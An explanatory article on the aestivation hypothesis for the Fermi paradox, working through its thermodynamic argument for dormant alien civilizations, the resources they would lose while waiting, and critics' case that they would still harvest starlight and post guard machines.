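# The aestivation hypothesis and the objection from unclaimed resources

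## The 2017 proposal that civilizations wait for a colder universe

The aestivation hypothesis is a proposed explanation for why astronomers see no sign of alien civilizations. Under this hypothesis, such civilizations exist but lie dormant until the universe cools, because computation takes less energy in colder surroundings. Aestivation is the hot-weather counterpart of hibernation. Critics object that a dormant civilization would still have reason to collect or guard the energy and matter now going to waste, and that astronomers would probably notice it doing so.

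In 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where is everybody?" The galaxy is old and has many planets. If even one civilization arose early and spread, we should be able to see what it built by now. *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024) estimates that the first advanced civilizations could have appeared five billion years ago, which leaves time for 192 consecutive crossings of the galaxy. Yet nobody has found a trace of one, and this mismatch is called the Fermi paradox. The usual answers are that humanity is alone, that others exist but have not come here, or that they are here but inconspicuous.

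Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) offered a version of the last answer in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, whose title is a line from H. P. Lovecraft. Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Milan Ćirković worked both there and at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade. Oxford's repository lists the paper in a November 2016 issue of the Journal of the British Interplanetary Society, but the preprint is dated 10 May 2017. The journal manuscript cites an article from 2017, so the issue presumably came out later than its cover date.

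In 1979, the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that living things could hibernate to stretch a limited supply of energy in the far future. The 2017 proposal applied this idea to the present. In this scenario, an early civilization expands, secures its raw materials and then shuts down nearly everything. Armstrong and Sandberg had already calculated that the resources of one solar system would be enough to send colonizing probes to nearly every other system in a large part of the visible universe. The work at each stop would be small and brief, so an observer who arrived late, as humans did, could easily have missed it.

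### Why computation costs less in the cold

The hypothesis depends on civilizations wanting to compute as much as possible. Sandberg and colleagues argue that almost any goal, such as creating happy minds or gaining knowledge, requires information processing, so the amount of computation is a fair measure of what a civilization can achieve, even if computing is not its final goal. They concede that the case for waiting would fail if energy could produce value directly, without computation.

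Temperature matters to computation because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls as the surroundings get colder. A bit of computer memory holds a 0 or a 1, and erasing it means resetting it to a known state, say 0, whatever it held before. Two possible starting states then lead to a single final one. The laws of physics do not let an isolated system merge distinct states in this way, so the lost distinction has to reappear in the surroundings as entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements a system might be in. In 1961 Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing one bit into surroundings at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. This result is called Landauer's principle. *Slysh haloes* (Garrett, 2026), a study of how astronomers might detect very cold computers, gives the minimum as 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature and 9.6 ×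 10^-23 joules at 10 kelvin. At these minimums, a joule can erase thirty times as many bits at 10 kelvin as at room temperature.

Computers can avoid most erasure. Charles Bennett, later a critic of the aestivation hypothesis, showed in 1973 that a machine can keep all its intermediate results, copy out the answer and then run backwards to its starting state. Only setting the inputs and writing the output have to use energy. If no other factor mattered, a civilization could compute with almost no energy at any temperature and would have no reason to wait.

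Even the best possible computer must erase some bits, because errors occur. Heat occasionally knocks a stored bit over the energy barrier that holds it in place, and quantum tunnelling lets a bit slip through the barrier even in the cold. Correcting an error again merges states, because it returns a memory that might have gone wrong in any of several ways to the one right state. The machine can delay this energy use by moving the error onto a spare bit, but it must reset the spare before reusing it. Preparing N blank bits of fresh memory also takes at least N kT ln 2 of energy. A computer with a finite store of energy will therefore eventually run out.

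Refrigerating its machines does not save a civilization energy either. Moving heat Q from hardware at temperature T to warmer surroundings at temperature T_s takes work of at least Q(T_s − T)/T, a standard limit that Garrett gives. For one erased bit, Q is kT ln 2, so the refrigerator needs k(T_s − T) ln 2. Adding the kT ln 2 for the erasure itself brings the total to kT_s ln 2, the same energy needed to erase the bit at the temperature of the surroundings.

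What matters, then, is the coldest bath on offer, a bath being surroundings so large that a civilization's heat does not change their temperature. Sandberg and colleagues choose the cosmic background, the radiation left over from the early universe, now at about 2.7 kelvin. They mention in a note that the horizons of very large black holes are colder still at present. (Critics argued in 2019 that waste entropy has other places to go today, which would undo much of what follows.)

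If the background serves as the bath, an erasure at 2.7 kelvin takes about 2.6 × 10^-23 joules, so one joule is enough for about 4 × 10^22 erasures. The background will keep cooling as space expands, and Sandberg and colleagues put the lowest temperature the surroundings can reach at 2.67 × 10^-30 kelvin. At that temperature one joule is enough for about 4 × 10^52 erasures, which is the claimed gain of 10^30.

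In their most striking illustration, converting the Earth's entire mass, 5.9 × 10^24 kilograms, into energy and using it at the final temperature would allow roughly a hundred times as much computation as converting the entire observable universe, 6 × 10^52 kilograms, today. The universe has about 10^28 times the Earth's mass, but each joule allows 10^30 times as much computation at the final temperature.

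### When the wait would end

The temperature of the background falls in inverse proportion to the stretching of space. Dark energy, the unexplained component that makes the expansion accelerate, will in the long run stretch space exponentially if its density stays constant. The temperature then follows

T(t) = T₀ e^(−Ht),

where T₀ is the present temperature and H the long-run rate of expansion.

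This cooling has a floor. In such a universe there are regions so distant that light leaving them now will never arrive, and the horizon that marks them off gives out an extremely faint thermal radiation of its own. Its temperature, the de Sitter temperature T_dS, is the 2.67 × 10^-30 kelvin of the example. Setting T(t) equal to T_dS and solving for the time gives

t = (1/H) ln(T₀/T_dS).

The logarithm of 10^30 is about 69, and 1/H is about 17 billion years once dark energy dominates, so the wait is a little over a trillion years. Sandberg and colleagues give 1.4 trillion. (They print H where the formula needs 1/H, a slip, since H is a rate and the result has to be a time.)

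The temperature floor also gives the civilization a reason to stop waiting. If the universe cooled forever, it would always be better to spend the energy later, and a civilization that always chose the better date would never spend any. Sandberg and colleagues call this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". With a floor, further waiting eventually gains nothing, and the civilization should wake. It should not start early at a modest pace either, because the value of a joule grows exponentially until near the end of the wait, so energy spent early achieves almost nothing by comparison.

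A civilization may have reason to wake sooner. At around 10^-8 kelvin, tunnelling replaces heat as the main source of memory errors, and further cooling does little to make storage more reliable. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that the universe will reach this temperature in about 270 billion years, which fits today's expansion rate. The slower long-run rate would make it nearer 330 billion. A civilization that woke then would gain a factor of about 3 × 10^8.

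Waste heat limits the gain too. A civilization that computes warms itself above its surroundings, and the faster it spends energy the warmer it gets. For a fixed store of energy, the total number of erasures falls as the fourth root of the power, so slow spending wins. Sandberg and colleagues work through a civilization the size of a galactic supercluster, 50 megaparsecs in radius, that burns all its ordinary matter:

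- If protons decay after 10^33 years and it has to finish by then, it runs at 5.7 × 10^21 watts, about the output of a dim red dwarf star, and at 7.6 × 10^-6 kelvin.
- If it can hold itself to 10^-8 kelvin, it needs only about 10^10 watts, like a large power station, and achieves some 10^93 erasures over 5.7 × 10^44 years.
- Close to the de Sitter temperature it could reach 10^115 erasures, with a pause of 100 quadrillion years after each one.

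The case with the deadline yields a gain of only about 4 × 10^5 over computing at 2.7 kelvin, and the 10^-8 kelvin case works only if protons last far longer than 10^33 years. The famous 10^30 is an upper limit, and Sandberg and colleagues say the practical figure will be lower, though still astronomical. Even a factor of several hundred thousand is worth waiting for if little is lost by waiting.

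The schedule also depends on dark energy staying constant. Sandberg and colleagues considered two departures from this. If dark energy grew until it tore everything apart, a civilization should spend its energy before that date, which is probably remote. If the horizon gave off no radiation, a civilization should wait even longer. As of 2026, the evidence for change is suggestive but unsettled. Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Supernovae Unite*, combined 2,884 likely supernovae with other measurements and found a 3.3-sigma preference for dark energy that varies over time, though a Bayesian comparison favoured it only weakly. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, reports that cosmologists are divided and that the expansion has a remote chance of one day reversing. The background would then warm up again, and a civilization could wait too long.

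### Why anyone would be so patient

A gain a trillion years off is worth little to anyone who discounts the future, valuing benefits less the later they come. Sandberg and colleagues give several reasons to expect low discounting. Much discounting reflects the risk of dying before enjoying a postponed good, and a mature civilization has presumably reduced its dangers. Intergalactic colonization also selects for patient civilizations, since impatient ones never undertake it and so never come to own large volumes of space. An old civilization has also "seen it all" and misses little by sleeping through the present era. Some philosophers hold that discounting makes sense for commodities but not for well-being itself.

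The strongest argument for waiting is that a civilization that runs as software, or can suspend itself safely, would not experience the delay. It could do vastly more computation when it woke, so even a fairly impatient one might choose to wait.

Under the cooling law, the value of a joule grows at the rate H, about 6 percent per billion years, so a civilization that discounts the future by calendar time at any higher constant rate should not wait at all. Suspension solves the problem of impatience, because the sleeper experiences no delay, but it does not reduce danger. If the chance of losing everything during the sleep exceeds about 6 percent per billion years, the expected gain from waiting disappears.

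### The six assumptions

Sandberg and colleagues set out what has to be true for aestivation to explain the missing aliens:

1. Some civilizations matured much earlier than humanity.
2. They can expand over large volumes and control what is in them.
3. They have solved their coordination problems.
4. A civilization can hold its volume against others.
5. Some fraction of mature civilizations aestivate.
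6. Aestivation is largely invisible.

They regard the first two as likely, and point out that if either is false, the Fermi paradox has another answer, because either no civilization had a head start or none can spread. They find the third and fourth hard to judge, and both matter later to the question of who guards the resources and against whom. They keep the fifth deliberately weak and justify it by the size of the computational gain.

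The sixth explains the paradox. On their own, the other five make it worse, because astronomers should have seen an ancient, well-organized civilization in secure possession of whole galaxies. An active one would be hard to hide because, as Garrett explains, a civilization that uses much of a star's light must eventually release the energy as heat. Astronomers have searched for that heat for decades. One recent search, Project Hephaistos, covered five million stars, and follow-up observations suggest that dusty background galaxies contaminate many of its candidates.

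A dormant civilization does almost nothing, so it gives off almost no heat. It does not need to hide, except perhaps at its core, and Sandberg and colleagues observe that nearly any number of such civilizations could sit unnoticed in the outskirts of the galaxy. But to stay unnoticed, a civilization would also have to protect its fuel without being detected. Stars shine and galaxies shed gas throughout the wait, and a civilization that plans to use all of that matter and energy later has a motive to interfere. Sandberg and colleagues accept this and base their main empirical prediction on it, which is that astronomers should find something strongly damping the natural processes that would leave less for computation in the far future.

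## What is lost during the wait, and the authors' reply

While a civilization sleeps, it loses starlight and gas, and the expansion of the universe carries most galaxies out of its reach. Commenters on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, objected that a tank of gas may go further in a colder world, but "the universes gas tank leaks". They argued that aliens should therefore gather their hydrogen now and use it later, and that we would see them gathering it.

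Sandberg and colleagues reply that a civilization should prevent a loss only if doing so uses fewer resources than it saves. They argue that aestivation makes sense only if the losses during the wait are tiny compared with the resources needed to prevent them. The 10^30 gain from waiting does not affect this comparison, because a joule spent on prevention would have been worth as much in the colder future as a joule saved.

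They start by listing what a civilization could own within two volumes of space. The smaller extends to 100 megaparsecs, or 326 million light-years, about the scale of a supercluster of galaxies. The larger includes everything that probes could reach at 99 percent of the speed of light.

| Resource | Within 100 megaparsecs (kg) | Within reach at 99% of light speed (kg) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
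| Planets and other condensed matter | 3.92 × 10^42 | 2.68 × 10^47 | 0.001% |
| Stars, including dead ones | 2.74 × 10^45 | 1.88 × 10^50 | 0.8% |
| Black holes | 8.25 × 10^43 | 5.65 × 10^48 | 0.02% |
| Gas between the stars | 8.70 × 10^44 | 5.95 × 10^49 | 0.3% |
| Gas between the galaxies | 4.66 × 10^46 | 3.19 × 10^51 | 14% |
| Dark matter | 2.81 × 10^47 | 1.92 × 10^52 | 85% |
| Total | 3.31 × 10^47 | 2.27 × 10^52 | 100% |

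Ordinary matter can serve as fuel or material for computers and memory. Dark matter, the unseen substance that makes up most of the mass of galaxies, could at best serve as fuel, if a civilization found a way to annihilate it. Sandberg and colleagues assume that starlight, neutrinos and stars that escape from their galaxies become too thinly spread ever to be used.

### Starlight

The Sun radiates 3.8 × 10^26 watts. Over a lifetime of 10 billion years, or 3.16 × 10^17 seconds, that comes to about 1.2 × 10^44 joules. Dividing by c² gives the mass that leaves as light:

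M_loss = L t / c² ≈ 1.35 × 10^27 kg,

where L is the Sun's power and t its lifetime. This is 0.068 percent of the Sun's mass. Heavier stars burn brighter but die sooner, so Sandberg and colleagues take lifetime output to be proportional to mass and treat this fraction as typical. They conclude that starlight is no great waste for a civilization that can convert mass into energy. Fusion even does the sleepers a small service, since it makes heavier nuclei that may be better for building computers.

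Sandberg later gave a higher figure in the interview *Where are the aliens?* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), saying that stars turn about 0.5 percent of their mass-energy into light and heat. The two figures describe different amounts of fusion. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7 percent of the mass fused. A Sun-like star fuses only about a tenth of its mass in 10 billion years, so it releases about 0.07 percent of its total mass as energy. A star that fused all its hydrogen, a little over 70 percent of its mass, would release about 0.5 percent.

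The higher figure better suits a wait of more than a trillion years, because small red dwarfs burn nearly all their hydrogen given enough time, and the gas that dying stars shed goes into new stars. Sandberg and colleagues themselves expect the mix of elements to approach 20 percent hydrogen over 10^12 years. If hydrogen starts at about 75 percent, 55 percent of the mass fuses, and the loss is about 0.4 percent, six times the figure in their derivation.

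Either loss is small only if a civilization can turn mass wholly into energy. If it can only use fusion, it can extract just 0.5 percent of hydrogen's mass as energy. A Sun-like star wastes about a seventh of that energy in 10 billion years. By the time the sleepers woke, the stars would have burned more than 70 percent of their hydrogen.

Sandberg and colleagues accept that if fusion were a major loss, it would be rational to stop fusion in stars or to catch their light with Dyson shells, swarms of collectors that surround a star and capture most of its output. They add that observations rule out both activities on a large scale. In their reply, they therefore assume, beyond the six assumptions they list, that mature civilizations can convert matter into energy almost completely.

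Even with that technology, the small percentage lost must still be compared with the resources needed to prevent the loss. Sandberg told Wiblin and Harris that a civilization will not turn off the stars if doing so takes more than 0.5 percent of their mass-energy. He thought that Dyson shells, too, might not be worth the effort in the long run. But the 2017 paper does not estimate the resources a shell would require, and the mass of material, at least, seems small compared with the energy it would collect. In the same interview, Sandberg described dismantling Mercury to build solar collectors, and the light that the Sun gives off in its lifetime is equivalent to the mass of about 4,000 Mercuries.

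The collectors would also need upkeep. According to the astrophysicist Brian Lacki, whose work the spaceflight blog Centauri Dreams describes, the collectors in an abandoned swarm start to collide after roughly one orbital period divided by the fraction of the star they cover. A swarm at the Earth's distance that covered the whole star would last about a year. The sleepers would need working machines around every star throughout the wait, and somewhere to store the energy. Nobody knows whether this would use up more than they would gain from the light.

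### Black holes and escaping gas

Sandberg and colleagues estimate that about 2.5 percent of the matter now going into stars ends up in black holes. A civilization might still extract energy from a black hole, but it cannot get the atoms back, so this loss matters most to civilizations that are short of building material.

Prevention would mean stopping the formation of stars above about 25 solar masses. Extra dust makes a collapsing gas cloud cool faster and break into smaller clumps, which become smaller stars. The dust would need to be only about one part in 100,000 of the gas by mass. A galaxy that forms one solar mass of stars a year would need 10^-5 solar masses of dust a year, and its stars produce about 250 times that amount of heavy elements. Bursts of radiation might also break up a cloud, using about as much energy as the Sun emits in a thousand years.

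By the authors' own test, a civilization that values matter should do this, because it would use one part in 100,000 to save one part in 40. The result should be a visible shortage of heavy blue-white stars and of starbursts, episodes of very rapid star formation, but astronomers observe no such shortage. Sandberg suggested to Wiblin and Harris that seeding the clouds may be unnecessary, because within a few tens of billions of years blue-white stars will be rare anyway and long-lived red dwarfs will dominate. That limits the total loss, but it hardly explains why a sleeper would accept the present loss when stopping it would take so little.

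How much is lost to galactic winds is less clear. Star formation and active galactic centres blow gas out of galaxies, expelling 0.01 to 10 times the mass of new stars. Starbursts can drive 10^5 to 10^6 solar masses out of a dwarf galaxy, and 10^8 to 10^10 out of the most luminous infrared galaxies. In large galaxies, however, the dark matter halo retains most of the gas. Perhaps less than 4 percent escapes, and infalling gas may more than replace it.

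Sandberg and colleagues therefore leave open whether a civilization would bother. It could damp down star formation, as with the black holes, and keep the galaxy's centre quiet. They also consider enclosing the Milky Way in a graphene balloon, but reject the idea. The balloon would weigh 1.8 million solar masses and save only about ten times its own weight, while collecting enough carbon to build it would mean mining 400 million solar masses of stars or gas.

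### Colliding galaxies

Galaxies that collide can fling gas, stars and dark matter into intergalactic space. To avoid a collision, a civilization would have to change a galaxy's speed by 200 to 300 kilometres per second, which means throwing part of the galaxy away as exhaust. The rocket equation gives the mass that remains:

m₁ = m₀ e^(−Δv/v_e),

where m₀ is the starting mass, Δv the change in speed and v_e the speed of the exhaust. The best possible exhaust is light. Sandberg and colleagues put the loss in that case at 3.5 percent of the galaxy's mass. More than 95 percent of the mass is dark matter, so a civilization that could burn only ordinary matter would use up practically all of it. They conclude that civilizations interested in ordinary matter should generally let galaxies collide. One that wanted total mass-energy might think the manoeuvre worthwhile, and it would be very bright.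 Spread over a billion years, it would take 2 × 10^41 watts, the output of 500 trillion Suns.

However, the 3.5 percent does not follow from the equation. With exhaust at the speed of light, a change of 200 to 300 kilometres per second uses only 0.07 to 0.1 percent of the mass. The power falls to between 4 and 6 × 10^39 watts, still the output of at least 10 trillion Suns. The manoeuvre would use roughly 2 percent of the ordinary matter instead of nearly all of it.

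This correction makes the hypothesis harder to defend. If a collision throws out much more than 2 percent of a galaxy's ordinary matter, then civilizations that want matter also have a reason to steer their galaxies apart, and the lack of any such steering is evidence against those civilizations too. Sandberg and colleagues call the losses from collisions potentially significant but do not estimate them.

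A cruder method would expel stars as exhaust. Giant mirrors would use a star's light to push it towards close encounters with other stars, until it swung past the central black hole and left the galaxy at about 1,000 kilometres per second. Sandberg and colleagues say this would use 10 percent of the mass, though their equation gives 18 to 26 percent. They expect streams of ten billion such stars to be very noticeable.

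### Matter that expansion carries away

Expansion puts far more matter out of reach than all the other processes. Gravity holds a cluster together if it is dense enough, but the clusters move apart until no signal can cross between them. Sandberg and colleagues cite estimates that the Local Group, which contains the Milky Way and Andromeda, will be entirely separate in 100 billion years, and that typical clusters will be isolated in about 120 billion. Centauri Dreams' *Autumn Among the Galaxy Clusters* (2024) reports that the physicist Dan Hooper arrives at the same figure for the Local Group. Because 100 billion years is less than a tenth of the wait, a civilization that wants distant matter must start collecting it before it wakes.

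In a passage quoted by The Next Web (2018), Hooper concluded that an advanced civilization determined to use as much energy as possible would secure as many stars as it could before they became inaccessible. The SETI Institute explains that such a civilization might move each star by surrounding it with swarms of solar panels, which would collect its light to power some kind of rocket engine.

Sandberg and colleagues calculate how much a civilization could bring home. Matter at distance r recedes at about H₀r, where H₀ is the present rate of expansion, and has to cancel that speed by burning part of itself. With light as the exhaust, the mass that arrives is

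m₁ = m₀ exp(−artanh(H₀r/c)).

Fifty-eight percent of the mass arrives from a region receding at half the speed of light, and 23 percent from one receding at nine tenths of the speed of light. The mass arriving from the edge of a supercluster outwards totals 12,427 times the supercluster's own mass, or 35 percent of the matter in the whole volume.

That total assumes that the civilization already has machines in every distant galaxy. It would have to send them, and the galaxies would recede further while the machines traveled. Even if the machines travel out at the speed of light, the total falls to 2,705 times the supercluster's mass, and only 7.7 percent of the matter survives the trip. If dark matter and diffuse gas cannot power the move, the total falls by another two orders of magnitude, to a few tens of times the supercluster's mass, and escaping the clusters' gravity reduces it further.

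Even the lowest of these figures is a large loss. The cargo supplies its own fuel, so collecting it is also worth the resources used, at least for a civilization that wants its resources in one place. The operation would be hard to miss, because it would turn much of the mass of entire galaxies into radiation. Most of the radiation would point away from the collecting civilization, but Sandberg and colleagues expect observers near the middle to still notice what scattered back.

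### Which sleepers remain

Sandberg told Wiblin and Harris that nobody appears to be moving galaxies around in the visible universe. He and his co-authors accept that this means no civilization there is trying to gather as much mass-energy as possible in causal contact, meaning close enough together for signals to pass between its parts. They also accept that the absence of galactic steering limits how many sleepers can regard dark matter halos as valuable fuel.

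They are left with two possibilities. Sleepers might have no interest in anything beyond their own galaxy or supercluster and little use for extra matter or energy, or they might spread across the universe without minding that their settlements will lose touch. Sandberg and Ćirković (2017) explain the difference in *The Aestivation hypothesis*, a popular outline of the paper. If a civilization wants as many happy minds as possible, those minds don't need to talk to one another, so it should settle as many clusters as it can and let them drift apart. A civilization that wants to produce the deepest possible philosophy has to keep all its parts in contact, so expanding beyond one bound supercluster is pointless unless it can bring the matter back.

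Civilizations that stay at home and sleep do little to solve the Fermi paradox. Sandberg and colleagues note that such civilizations might be common but would not prevent impatient, visible ones from existing elsewhere. A civilization with little use for extra energy would also have less reason to wait, because the argument for waiting assumes that nearly every goal benefits from more resources.

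The hypothesis therefore has to rely mostly on widely spread sleeping civilizations. They can ignore the separation of clusters, but each of their settlements still loses starlight, gas and heavy stars while it sleeps. One of the paper's authors saw this as a problem and conceded in *Hidden universal expansion*, a post announcing the paper, that even sleeping civilizations should have automated processes to collect intergalactic gas and keep stars from drifting out of galaxies. Intergalactic gas is 93 percent of the ordinary matter in the inventory, and the paper does not estimate the resources needed to collect it.

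Sandberg and colleagues tell astronomers to look for signs that something is reducing the losses, and for gravitationally bound structures more massive than standard cosmology predicts for their size. In their outline, Sandberg and Ćirković also list galaxies where few heavy stars form. They report that observations so far do not seem to show anything reducing these losses.

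## Why critics said sleepers would still harvest and guard

When Stuart Armstrong announced Sandberg and colleagues' paper on the rationality forum LessWrong on 11 May 2017, he called its conclusions "likely wrong", although he had co-written it. He thought the physics was correct but expected sleepers to gather stray stars and cosmic dust, and he conceded much the same in *Hidden universal expansion*.

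The pseudonymous essayist gwern commented that the losses from burning stars may be small beside a gain of 10^30 but are still enormous, and should lead to far more colonization and stellar engineering than the authors allow for. Another commenter objected that the authors do not explain how capturing starlight now would reduce the total computation done over the life of the universe.

### Stray stars and intergalactic gas

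The case for gathering stars is weaker than Armstrong's remark suggests. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that chance encounters would take 10^19 years to scatter a galaxy's stars, about seven million times as long as the sleepers would wait. Galaxy collisions would cause losses much sooner, but Sandberg and colleagues did not estimate those losses.

A civilization could gain more by collecting stars from other clusters. Centauri Dreams' *A Look at Dark Energy & Long-Term Survival* reports Dan Hooper's estimate that a civilization able to move stars at as much as a tenth of the speed of light could collect them from up to 65 megaparsecs (212 million light-years) away. Hooper told Science News that this "would not be a subtle activity". Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb doubted that anyone would need to do it, because large clusters already hold plenty of stars. His answer works for a civilization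 that wants its resources in one place and can choose where to live, but it gives no reason to abandon the stars elsewhere if more resources are always better.

Intergalactic gas makes up most of the ordinary matter, but it is extremely thin. By the authors' inventory, one kilogram fills a cube about 1.4 million kilometres on a side, roughly the width of the Sun. Converted entirely into energy, it would release as much as a 20-megaton bomb. To gain energy, a collector would have to sweep the whole cube using less than that. The authors' reply that prevention may use more than it saves is most plausible here, although gas is denser near galaxies and a civilization could start collecting there.

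### Catching starlight while asleep

Starlight is much easier to collect, because it all starts from a small, known place. The commenter's point about mechanism amounts to a dominance argument. One plan dominates another if it is never worse and sometimes better. Suppose two civilizations sleep until the same date with the same store of fuel, but only the second collects starlight. If the collectors use up none of the stored fuel, the second civilization can do everything the first can and more. The gain from waiting is a reason to save fuel, but the stars burn theirs anyway, so the size of that gain doesn't affect the comparison.

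The commenter gave no figures, but those in the paper allow a rough calculation. The stars within 100 megaparsecs have a mass of 2.74 × 10^45 kilograms. If they turn the same fraction of their mass into light as the Sun does, that light carries about 1.7 × 10^59 joules.

| Use of the energy | Bit erasures |
|---|---|
| Starlight escapes | 0 |
| Starlight used at once, at 2.7 kelvin | 6 × 10^81 |
| Starlight stored until the universe reaches 10^-8 kelvin | 2 × 10^90 |
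| For comparison: a supercluster's ordinary matter, burned at 10^-8 kelvin | 10^93 |

The stored starlight would add about 0.2 percent to the supercluster's total. That total assumes roughly 2 × 10^45 kilograms of fuel, a little less than the mass of the stars alone. If the civilization could also burn all the gas within 100 megaparsecs, the starlight would add only 0.004 percent. Even the smallest gain in the table is 300 quadrillion times what humanity could compute today by converting the Earth into energy.

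The authors' cost reply denies that the collectors use up none of the stored fuel. Harvesting pays only if

E_stored > m_used c² + E_upkeep,

where E_stored is the light's energy after losses in storage, m_used is the matter that the collectors use up for good, and E_upkeep is the energy spent on running and repairing them. As in the authors' own test, future temperature drops out.

For a Sun-like star, the left side is equivalent to the mass of about 4,000 Mercuries. If a swarm of collectors had the mass of Mercury and storage were perfect, the civilization could replace the whole swarm every 2.5 million years without losing more than it gained.

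Real swarms might wear out faster. Lacki, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025), explains that collectors collide because they need orbits tilted at many different angles to catch light in all directions, so their velocities differ by about the orbital speed. Only a limited number of belts fit around a star without crossing. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, collectors would collide at tens of kilometres per second. But much of the wreckage would stay in orbit, where repair machines could recycle it, so frequent repairs need not use up much matter.

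It is harder to assess how well a civilization could store starlight's energy. Sandberg and colleagues suggest bringing distant matter home by beaming energy into a black hole and extracting it later, which might work for starlight too. A civilization with no good way to store the energy could use the light at once and still gain the 6 × 10^81 erasures.

*Eternity in six hours* (2013), Armstrong and Sandberg's earlier study of colonization from a single solar system, also makes it hard to see why construction would take too many resources. According to a reader's comment in the newsletter of the research group Forethought, their plan has a Dyson swarm built from Mercury in three decades. A civilization that spreads in this way knows how to build collectors and has self-replicating machines wherever it arrives. The resources used and gained both grow with the number of stars, so a swarm that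 gains more than it uses at one Sun-like star should do so at others like it. However, little can be inferred about a trillion years of upkeep from three decades of construction, and the reply that harvesting would use more than it gains now depends mainly on upkeep and storage.

A civilization might also leave the light uncollected because it has little use for more computation. The authors suggest that value may rise more than proportionally with resources. The LessWrong commenter replied that a civilization with such values would prefer a 1 percent chance of 10^63 erasures to a near certainty of 10^60, and would be unlikely to leave free energy unused. The commenter thought it more sensible for value to grow very slowly, roughly as a power of the logarithm of computation.

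Suppose value is the logarithm of the number of erasures and extinction counts as zero. Waiting until the universe cools to 10^-8 kelvin raises the supercluster's total from about 10^85 to 10^93, making the outcome about 9 percent more valuable. Collecting the starlight adds less than one part in 100,000. A civilization with these values would give up the harvest if building collectors raised its risk of destruction by even that much, for instance by attracting rivals. Because extinction counts as zero, it would also have a strong reason to post guards.

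### Guards for a trillion years

Sandberg and colleagues accept that a civilization that went to sleep without leaving a guard might wake to find that latecomers had taken its domain. They therefore expect it to leave machines behind to watch the domain and stop anything that lowers its value. These machines would restrain impatient members of the civilization as well as invaders and young civilizations. One likely rule is a ban on launching self-replicating probes for large-scale colonization.

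The caretakers would have to survive micrometeors, cosmic rays and accidents for the whole wait. The authors' solution is to keep spare copies and slowly add more, at a logarithmic rate. Suppose that each copy has a one in ten chance of destruction in any century, and that the survivors then replace what they lost. With n copies, the chance of losing all of them in the same century is 10^-n. If the machines add two copies for every tenfold increase in elapsed time, then

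n = 2 log₁₀ t,

and the chance of total loss in century t is 1/t². These chances add up to a finite sum even over infinite time, so the chance of lasting forever stays above zero. A trillion years would require only about 20 copies. The calculation assumes that accidents strike the copies independently, and a design flaw that they all shared would defeat it.

Such guards could be nearly invisible. The LessWrong commenter who favoured slowly growing value imagined a half-hidden observatory in almost every star system, running on a couple of gigawatts from solar panels on asteroids. The Sun puts out about 10^17 times as much power. The commenter thought a couple of thousand tons of mature equipment in a system would make it practically impossible to invade.

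Other mature civilizations would be more dangerous than young ones. Sandberg and colleagues expect two expanding civilizations to have nearly equal resources where they meet, because each can summon help only from places its signals have reached. They could fight, agree on a border or merge. A defender might make invasion pointless by threatening to destroy its own resources, and the expansion of space would eventually separate the two sides.

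One commenter on *Hidden universal expansion*, Armstrong's companion post, held that the scorched-earth threat removes every rational motive for war. Another answered that forcing a rival to destroy its own resources is a good way to get rid of a future competitor. Sandberg and colleagues also allow that some civilizations would fight over values. For example, one devoted to preventing suffering might attack a neighbour that planned to create a great deal of it.

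These guards make it harder to defend the reply that harvesting would take too many resources. If self-repairing machines already watch each star for a trillion years, the civilization already provides much of the upkeep that a harvest would need. It would only have to add collectors, a way to repair them, and storage for the energy.

### Which rivals are worth stopping

gwern found a contradiction in the idea of guards. If sleepers can afford to let the stars burn out because the loss is trivial, they should not mind an impatient civilization that builds Dyson spheres and computes early.

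This is a good objection when applied to starlight, because a rival that only catches starlight takes energy the sleepers have already given up. But a rival that can convert matter into energy would consume the stars themselves, and more than 99 percent of their mass-energy would otherwise still be there when the sleepers woke. Guards could ignore the first kind of rival and stop the second without contradiction.

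However, if the guards tolerated starlight collectors, there would be Dyson shells for astronomers to find. The hypothesis can explain a sky without them only if the guards forbid even harmless collecting. They might do so as a precaution, because a civilization with a Dyson swarm could launch probes and may later consume more than starlight. This makes the policy consistent, but guards strong enough to stop others from enclosing stars could presumably enclose the stars themselves.

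They would also do well to act early. Sandberg and colleagues model a young civilization of radius r whose defences grow with its volume, r³. The sleepers' call for help spreads outward as a sphere, so their reinforcements arrive at a rate that grows as t². In the likeliest reading of the model, the sleepers gain the upper hand when

ηt² > αr³,

where η measures how efficiently they move equipment and α the defenders' firepower. The time needed then grows as r^1.5 and the cost, which the authors take to grow as t³, as r^4.5. (They print r^2, apparently because they turned an exponent upside down.) If the young civilization doubles its radius, it becomes about 23 times as costly to subdue.

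Humans could test for guards by launching a self-replicating probe and seeing whether anything stopped it. The test is dangerous. Wiblin and Harris warn that humanity might not notice the outposts until it broke the sleepers' rules, and that it might be destroyed for doing so. If nothing stopped the probe, that would still be weak evidence against guards, because they might be waiting to intercept it at its destination.

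One LessWrong commenter wondered why guards would let a civilization get that far, when they could have diverted a meteor to solve the problem centuries ago. Another replied that if they had, nobody would be here to ask. That is true, but it doesn't make lenient guards more likely. Sandberg and colleagues note that humans could not exist if the guards' policy were to prevent young civilizations from arising. The guards in their hypothesis must therefore let humans develop, while either setting some upper limit or eventually bringing them into the sleepers' own system.

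A commenter suggested that a civilization might be this lenient because, if additional resources add little to what it values, it would lose almost nothing by giving latecomers a small region of their own. Giving away one part in 10^12 of its resources might be enough to explain the present silence. In this version, the civilization left room for humans out of generosity and has kept everyone else from spreading.

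### One defector is enough

An explanation based on what civilizations choose to do has to cover all of them. If each of 1,000 independent civilizations had a 1 percent chance of building something visible, the chance that none of them did would be

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004,

or about one in 23,000. Even a faction within one civilization could spoil the silence. gwern saw no special reason to expect universal coordination or near-zero interest rates, and added that evolution favours whoever grows fastest. Civilizations that used matter and energy now would soon outnumber those that saved them.

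Sandberg and colleagues concede that voluntary agreement on this scale is implausible, but answer that an old civilization could enforce restraint throughout its domain. If the domain was large enough, it would look from the inside as if every civilization had made the same choice. Defectors might exist beyond the border, too far away for us to see.

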